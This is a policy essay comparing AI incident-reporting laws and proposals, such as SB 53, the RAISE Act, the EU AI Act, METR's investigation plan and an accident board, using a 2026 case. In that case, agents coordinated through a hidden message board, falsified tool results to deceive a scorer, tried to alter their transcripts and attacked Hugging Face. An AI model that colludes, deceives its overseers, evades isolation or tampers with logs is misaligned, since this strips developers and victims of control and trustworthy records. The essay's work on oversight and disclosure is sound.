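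The message board alone was almost certainly not reportable in California. It caused no injury, and agents could use it without deceiving OpenAI, because they left their notes in a store the company's staff could read. They got around the isolation OpenAI had intended, but evading a control without deception is not enough for the fourth category. The same reasoning applies to the administrator rights agents gained on 26 June, unless they deceived OpenAI to get or keep them.

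Earlier reporting could have mattered. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If the board had been reportable and the 27 June alert had counted as discovery, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. But a shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the early event and the staff who see it recognise what it is.

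Even a report on the attack itself could have left out the board, because the required "short and plain statement" need not include how many agents took part, whether they communicated, or what instructions they had. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July did not mention the board, yet it already contained most of what the state would have required.

California also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Their published safety frameworks must also describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. A message board that lets supposedly isolated agents communicate would be relevant to such an assessment, but the company decides whether to discuss it. Arnold and Llerena warn that a law that requires companies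 to report their assessments but sets no minimum standards for them gives companies an incentive to assess less rigorously.

The penalties are modest, at most $1 million per violation, which is about two and a half times the value of the computing credits that OpenAI gave the July investigators. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against developers above the same revenue threshold. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

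In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have treated what happened in July in much the same way, had it been in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's in many respects. Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois (in SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically. So the board alone would not have been reportable in New York either, and the attack would have raised the same argument about deception.

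The required contents are also the same, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. They include whether the incident involved internal use, so New York's law covers models that a company has not released. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

The main difference is the deadline, which Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives as 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred. The deadline could be less strict than it looks. If staff notice a problem but the responsible leaders don't hear of it, as happened with the message board, the company may never make that determination and the 72 hours may not start.

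New York will also have a dedicated regulator. According to the law firm Davis Polk, an office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and enforce parts of it, and the state's Attorney General will enforce other parts. In California, reports go to an emergency services office, and only the Attorney General enforces the law.

### The EU's fuller reports

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the EU market, which broadly means models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these companies to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

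- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

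These reports must contain much more than the American ones. They cover the chain of events, the harm and its victims, and the company's response. They must also include a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that contributed to those outputs, and any safeguards that failed. Companies must add related patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses, and keep incident documentation for at least five years. A proper root cause analysis of the July incident would have had to cover the agents' prompts and the message board, but OpenAI would have written it and chosen which transcripts to quote.

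It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the EU. The attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies have five days to report under the Code. If that period began when OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations, it would have ended on 25 July. However, the Act's definition doesn't list such breaches, and a voluntary code can't extend that definition. OpenAI could argue that the attack caused none of the harms listed in the Act.

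The exemption for testing is a larger obstacle, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never released the internal research model that ran about 95% of the 700 attacking agents. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 35 or so, was already on the EU market, the exemption would not cover its agents, and the duty to report the attack could depend on them.

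The message board alone would not have met the Act's definition because it caused none of the listed harms. It would have been relevant only as part of the explanation for a later incident. The Commission also could not fine the providers of these models until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

### Has any company filed a report?

No company is publicly known to have reported a critical safety incident under SB 53 or a serious incident under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. New York's reporting duty has not begun. The lack of public reports is weak evidence that none exist, because reports to the California and EU authorities are confidential, and California exempts its reports from its public records law. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

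Beginning in January 2027, the office must produce anonymous, aggregated summaries each year of the incidents it has reviewed. These may show how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies were involved. Members of the public can also submit reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so Hugging Face could have submitted one. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

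There is better evidence that many incidents never had to be reported. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's office filed in November, states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report any of these incidents. Some could have been brief and harmless, but a regulator can't tell which were serious without hearing about them.

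*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena say the current definition is circular. A company has no duty to report an incident until it has determined both whether the incident involved deception and whether it pointed to a greater danger, but often nobody can answer those questions without an investigation.

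### Federal bills

No US federal law requires reports of this kind. Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main relevance to incident records |
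|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill, not passed | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed, not passed | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported this version, says it would have overridden new state laws on incident reporting and outside audits. Trahan's revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws.

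The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft from the same two lead sponsors, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm for an event to count as an incident, whereas most of the state categories do. The draft's definition also left out deception of the developer. A break-in like July's might have qualified more easily under that definition, but falsified transcripts would have had to qualify on other grounds.

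Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would not by itself have covered the internal research model that attacked Hugging Face, because the model was never on sale. To see this kind of behaviour, evaluators would need access while a company was still training and testing the model.

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to providing that, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies. How much they could learn about a group of agents would depend on whether they could search training transcripts and read raw reasoning, or only test finished models. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim such as Hugging Face would have a clearer basis for a lawsuit and could use it to seek the developer's records. Most of the measures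 would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027.

### Reporting, preserving and giving access

People who call for "mandatory disclosure" often mean one of three duties: reporting that an event happened, preserving the records of it, or giving an investigator access to those records. A company can fulfil any one of these without the others.

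Reporting alerts an authority that might not otherwise know it has something to investigate. SB 53 is mainly a reporting law, and a company can comply with it in a few sentences. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. OpenAI could therefore have filed in July, learned in August how the group had worked, and left the original report unchanged.

Preservation matters because companies routinely delete records. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts one of its published safety documents to keep the unredacted text for five years, but it has no equivalent rule for transcripts, prompts or messages between agents. Suppose a company deletes logs after 30 days and discovers an incident 28 days after it began. The logs from the first day will be deleted two days later, but the report isn't due for 15 days. The company could therefore file an accurate report on time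 after losing the record of how the incident began.

State officials have tried to fill this gap. Park reports that a group of Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, formally demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence from the July incident. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying any. The letter makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. But a preservation demand can't recover anything deleted before it arrived, and it doesn't entitle the sender to see the rest.

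SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a company's logs, question its staff or rerun its models, so doing any of these requires a separate power. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had to use an investigative subpoena to find out more about what happened in July, as Duball describes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta's office alleges in the complaint that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state had received less information about the agents' reasoning than Wijk and colleagues obtained by agreement.

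Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, so the lawsuit could eventually produce internal messages about the decision to keep running ExploitGym on 27 June. OpenAI could object to particular demands, and a judge would decide what it had to hand over.

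SB 53 offers one way around a company's refusal by protecting some employees who report to the Attorney General. A developer can't prohibit employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it can't retaliate against them for doing so. An engineer who knew that managers had ignored a message board might qualify, but only if the engineer's job involved managing those risks and the danger was serious enough.

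The EU has the strongest access powers of the three jurisdictions. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through software interfaces or to the source code. It can fine companies that refuse. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) also lets the EU share confidential information with authorities in other countries if they have suitable agreements, so European evidence could reach an American investigation. But the Commission can obtain the transcripts of an incident only if the company has kept them.

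## What fuller disclosure schemes have been proposed, and what are the objections?

Existing laws leave most transcripts with the company that produced them. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a plan for giving outside investigators much more access. Others have called for faster public reports, subpoenas or a permanent accident board.

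### METR's proposal

METR proposes that companies log every incident in which agents defied their developers' or users' intentions, then investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would like independent researchers to lead those investigations, or at least review them closely. The plan is titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, where "propensities" means what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

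METR asks for complete transcripts or working copies of the agents' environments, the ability to run the models involved, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests ablations, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The table lists each of METR's questions with the access it most depends on.

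| Question | Access it depends on most | Did Wijk and colleagues' agreement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards? | Environments and staff interviews | Yes, except how well the safeguards worked |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Complete transcripts | Yes |
| Did agents try to deceive people? | Raw chains of thought | Yes |
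| Did separate agents collude? | Transcripts of every agent involved | Yes |
| Was the incident part of a wider pattern? | Transcripts from other periods | No |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the models | No |
| Did training reinforce the behaviour, and did it emerge suddenly? | Searches of training data, ideally with ablations | No |
| Would the planned fixes address the causes? | Training records and the ability to run the corrected model | No |

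The investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI the day after METR published the plan. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the ExploitGym evaluation had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had an interest in that question, because a faulty test is less embarrassing than a faulty model. The question was still worth asking, since the impossible tasks turned out to matter a great deal.

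The table does not list every exclusion. Wijk and colleagues also could not examine whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyber misuse for the evaluation, and Wijk and colleagues could not assess whether those filters would have prevented the attack, although they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

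METR had expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fits the narrower kind. But METR's plan depends on companies agreeing to it, so a company can accept the narrow investigation and never allow the full one.

### Who could demand the transcripts?

The other proposals differ in who would read raw transcripts and whether anyone could force a company to hand them over.

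| Proposal | Who would see raw transcripts | Who could compel them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's plan | Independent researchers | Nobody |
| Faster, fuller public reports | Company staff, with extracts for the public | Nobody, unless a law requires the extracts |
| Congressional investigation | Members of Congress and their staff | A committee with subpoena power |
| Federal criminal investigation | Investigators and prosecutors | Prosecutors and courts |
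| Standing accident board | The board's investigators | The board, if a law gives it the power |
| Confidential sharing between companies | Probably only the company reporting the incident | Nobody |
| Access for vetted researchers | Approved researchers | A regulator, if a law gives it the power |

#### Faster and fuller reports

Critics have criticised both the content and the timing of OpenAI's disclosures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that OpenAI's technical report mostly confirmed what people already knew, left most of the important questions open, and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' use of the German wiki long before the public did. Agents had edited the wiki from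 an account whose name imitated an administrator's, and the real administrator had good reason to want an explanation.

Prompt reports also give other people a chance to save their own records. The agents stopped editing the wiki on 22 June, but the public learned about them on 4 September, 74 days later. By then, any website that deletes its server logs after 30 days would have lost its record of what those agents did.

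The disadvantage is that early explanations are often wrong. OpenAI first described models searching for test solutions, and Anthropic later withdrew its first account of why Claude had attacked real companies. A company could instead use its first report to give the dates, models, number of agents and affected systems, and to list the explanations it has not yet ruled out, without having to interpret the agents' reasoning.

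#### Congress and federal investigators

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman about plans to investigate OpenAI's role in the attack. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Hawley asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October. Midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Richard Blumenthal had sent a separate letter with a deadline of 24 September.

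The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before Hawley's deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026).

A subpoena can demand the documents themselves, whereas a letter lets the company write the answers. Refusing a subpoena can lead to contempt proceedings. Congress could use one to obtain the messages in which OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue. No outside researcher is known to have seen those messages.

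Congress could also subpoena METR, and the subpoena might override the investigators' duty of confidentiality to OpenAI. But the investigators saw only what OpenAI showed them, and other companies would become more reluctant to give researchers access. A subpoena to OpenAI would reach more records and do less damage to voluntary access.

Federal criminal investigators can also obtain search warrants. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. A criminal investigation would focus on whether a person or company broke the law, not on why the agents behaved as they did. If prosecutors used a grand jury, secrecy rules could keep much of the evidence from the public.

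#### Sharing between companies

An AI company could warn its competitors about an incident without telling the public. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI could have told other developers that its agents were leaving notes in a shared package store, and those developers could then have checked their own. Aviation has had a system like this since the 1970s. Pilots and others send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports.

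METR has already acted as an intermediary on a small scale. Four companies gave it non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report, which documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. Shared summaries can help a company recognise a problem, but they are poor evidence about causes because the reporting company decides what to include and recipients can't check the company's explanation against the transcripts.

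#### Access for vetted researchers

This approach would let researchers apply to study stored logs without waiting for a company to invite them. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model by letting vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. An equivalent rule for AI developers could let a university team repeat Wijk and colleagues' searches with an unrelated AI model.

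Much would depend on who approves the researchers, because a company with that power could turn down its critics. If a regulator approved them instead, the company could still object that a particular request would expose secrets, and somebody would have to settle the dispute.

### Would an aviation-style board work?

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted more than any of these arrangements. The reader asked for a neutral third party to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" and argued that, if companies refused, legislation should impose this for incidents above a set level of severity.

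The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records, examine the aircraft's recorders in its own laboratory, and publish its conclusions without the manufacturer's approval. It relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help, so Wijk and colleagues' dependence on OpenAI's staff was not unusual in itself. But companies that help the NTSB cannot limit its questions or redact its report.

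Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, complains that policymakers received the investigators' conclusions but nothing they could replay to test them. This is harder to dismiss than Ottenheimer's comparison of METR to a Boeing lobbyist wearing an NTSB badge, which seems unfair to investigators who took no fee and publicly listed the weaknesses of their own work.

#### Recorders and transcripts

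A flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and a separate device records cockpit sound. Regulators specify what these devices must capture, and their casings survive most crashes. Agent transcripts can reveal much more about why something happened, but they have no common standard, and the July agents worked hard to find ways to alter theirs.

Another problem with using flight data recorders as a model for AI is that they typically keep only the last 25 hours of data. In July, more than 53 hours passed between the first request on the main message board and an agent getting a Hugging Face server to release private data. A 25-hour recording that ended with the attack would have missed the board's origin and most of the agents' earlier attempts to deceive the scorer.

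#### Volume

Unexpected behaviour by AI agents is too common for a board to study every case, as it can with plane crashes. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, a total of 18 working days. Giving 10,000 episodes the same attention would take 180,000 working days, about 800 years of work for one person, and $4 billion in computing credits. Most episodes are much simpler than the July attack, but a board would still have to choose which to investigate fully. It could fully investigate incidents above a threshold and check a random sample of the rest to see whether companies were classifying serious incidents as minor.

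#### Secrets and reruns

An agent's reasoning may reveal how its developer trained it, whereas a flight recorder reveals few of a manufacturer's secrets. But even in aviation, investigators with full access do not publish everything. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, so it publishes written transcripts of the relevant parts.

Investigators of an AI attack have one large advantage over investigators of a plane crash, because a company can restart the model hundreds of times from just before the attack. Deleting the model would permanently remove that option. An AI accident board would therefore need the power to order a company to preserve a model, and isolated computers on which to run it.

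Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a different standing body. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026), it would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers, and most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Like the MONITOR Act, the proposal might have missed the internal research model, and it does not cover incident logs.

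### Objections to releasing more

#### Trade secrets

OpenAI withheld the number of agents, their budgets, parts of the model's training history and most of the raw reasoning. Competitors could learn from all of these and use the raw reasoning to train their own models.

Often, though, a ratio would be enough, and it would not reveal the total. For example, the percentage of ExploitGym runs that used the internal research model would show whether that model's agents were unusually likely to reach the message board, without disclosing how many agents OpenAI had launched.

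Ratios can't show whether training rewarded agents for refusing to give up. To find that out, someone would have to study the methods that OpenAI most wants to protect. Investigators could do this under a duty of confidentiality, but the public would have to rely on their judgement.

#### Credentials and vulnerabilities

Transcripts from a cyberattack can contain working passwords and descriptions of flaws in other companies' software. Wijk and colleagues left some of OpenAI's search terms out of their report because the terms would have named outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident.

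Companies can change passwords and fix many security flaws within weeks, so the presence of these in a log is often a reason to delay publishing it rather than withhold it permanently. Before release, they could replace each secret with a consistent label, such as "credential 7". A reader could then see that one agent found a credential, a second shared it and a third used it. Companies should still withhold passages describing methods that remain dangerous because other systems have the same flaws. The exact commands in those passages seldom help explain why an agent acted.

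#### Personal data

Agents took private database records from Hugging Face and shared them on the message board, so publishing a complete copy of the board might expose people who had nothing to do with OpenAI, and OpenAI can't consent on their behalf. Labels would help here too, although someone might still recognise a person from the surrounding details. Transcripts of agents doing customers' work would be harder to release than those from an evaluation, because personal or commercial information may appear throughout the task.

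#### Later training data

AI models learn from text on the internet, so publishing transcripts of agents organising an attack might lead later models to do the same. Anderson thinks the July incident will almost certainly appear in future training data. He does not expect a large effect from one incident, but worries that repeated ones could strengthen agents' tendency to form groups with each generation of models.

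Filtering might not remove the influence completely. Anderson points to research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from text that doesn't mention them. This could happen if a model that had encountered the message board later produced training data for its successors.

Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether the internal research model might have influenced OpenAI's products by generating their training data. Keeping the transcripts secret would not prevent this kind of influence, because it doesn't require publication.

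Published transcripts could carry a distinctive marker so that developers can exclude them from training data, and sit behind a login so that web crawlers don't collect them. People could still copy them elsewhere. A LessWrong commenter who wanted to honour the agent that refused to join the attack suggested that some examples might do good, and proposed testing whether training on that agent's story made other models behave better. Another commenter thought any effect would be too small to matter. An experiment with a small model could measure both the harm and the benefit before anyone released thousands of transcripts.

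#### Fewer companies volunteering

Companies may stop inviting investigators if critical reports hurt them, as Wijk and colleagues feared. They also have to consider that their disclosures could be used against them in lawsuits. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own admission that it lost control of agents.

With a legal requirement, a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by staying silent. Legislators could also limit how others use the findings. In US aviation, for example, people suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence. The same protection for AI companies would encourage them to cooperate, but it would make it harder for victims such as Hugging Face to prove their claims unless they could still obtain the underlying records.

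A company that must hand over its records may respond by keeping fewer of them, so any rule that requires access must also require the company to preserve its records.

### A layered arrangement

These objections mostly concern publication. They have much less force against storing the records or letting a few investigators read them in confidence. A scheme could therefore open the records in stages, with different readers at each one. For the July attack, it might look like this:

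| Layer | Readers | Explanations they could test |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve everything | Nobody outside the company | None yet |
| Raw access in a secure setting | Appointed investigators | All of those proposed for July, including the model's training if they can also rerun it |
| Random samples and a redaction statement | Anyone | Common misreadings of the task, the effect of impossible tasks, and whether peers made agents behave worse |
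| Later release | Anyone | Who organised whom, and whether a few agents planned to deceive people |

#### Preserve everything

Under this proposal, OpenAI would have stopped deleting relevant records on 27 June, when its staff traced the suspicious scanning to ExploitGym agents. The order to preserve records would cover the scorer's settings, the message boards, the training records and the model itself, as well as transcripts of uneventful runs for comparison.

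Text takes up little space. If 50,000 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would fill about 400 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. Copies of the agents' virtual computers would need far more.

The copies would have to be stored where the agents could not reach them. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

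An outside organisation could also hold a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that would change if anyone edited the logs but doesn't reveal their contents. Investigators could then check for themselves whether the company had altered the logs since that day. The fingerprint would not expose a false entry that an agent had made before it was calculated, such as the falsified tool results in July.

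#### Give investigators raw access

Investigators would choose which transcripts to read, and would read them on isolated computers from which they could not take copies. Outside organisations can have security failures too. Ottenheimer recounts that someone stole an access key from METR and used about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. Ottenheimer also reports that a flaw in a public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR says it believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. If a government or a neutral organisation ran the site, the company would not control the building, but moving the model there would create a new risk of theft.

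#### Publish random samples

The company would first give an outside organisation a numbered list of all the runs, and someone unconnected with the company would then pick the numbers. Otherwise the company could keep drawing samples until it found one it liked. If 10% of transcripts contain an embarrassing motive, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them. A company that could draw ten such samples and publish the best would have a 73% chance of finding one with no embarrassing motives.

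For July, the sample might include 100 agents that used the message board and 100 similar agents that never found it. Comparing them would show how much the two groups differed in how often they tried to break into outside companies, to within about 14 percentage points. The sample would be much less useful for rare behaviour. Even if none of the 100 agents from the board planned to deceive people, up to 3% of the 1,200 agents in the whole group, or 36, might still have done so.

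Few people would read 200 transcripts this long in full, so most would use AI models to search them. They could choose models from several developers, which would provide the independent check that Wijk and colleagues' analysis lacked.

A redaction statement would let readers work out how much the missing material could matter. If the company withheld 10 of 100 transcripts and a motive appeared in 36 of the other 90, the motive would be present in between 36% and 46% of all 100. If it withheld 60 and the motive appeared in 16 of the other 40, the range would be 16% to 76%. The motive appears in 40% of the published transcripts in both cases, but only the first range is narrow enough to be informative.

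The statement should also say who could have stopped publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but that it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a company with a veto could publish only the favourable reviews, each truthfully stating that nothing was redacted, so readers also need to know how many reviews the company had blocked.

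#### Release more later

The company would agree in advance on a date for releasing the rest, perhaps a year after the incident. By then it should have replaced the credentials and told other companies about the flaws. If it still wanted to withhold anything, it would have to justify each item to the investigators or a regulator.

Outsiders who had the message board and nearly all the transcripts could trace assignments from one agent to the next and repeat the searches for plans to deceive people. They still could not test whether OpenAI's training had caused the behaviour, because that requires the training records and the model. The company might have good reason to protect both for much longer than a year, so the public would still have to rely on the investigators' findings about the role of training.
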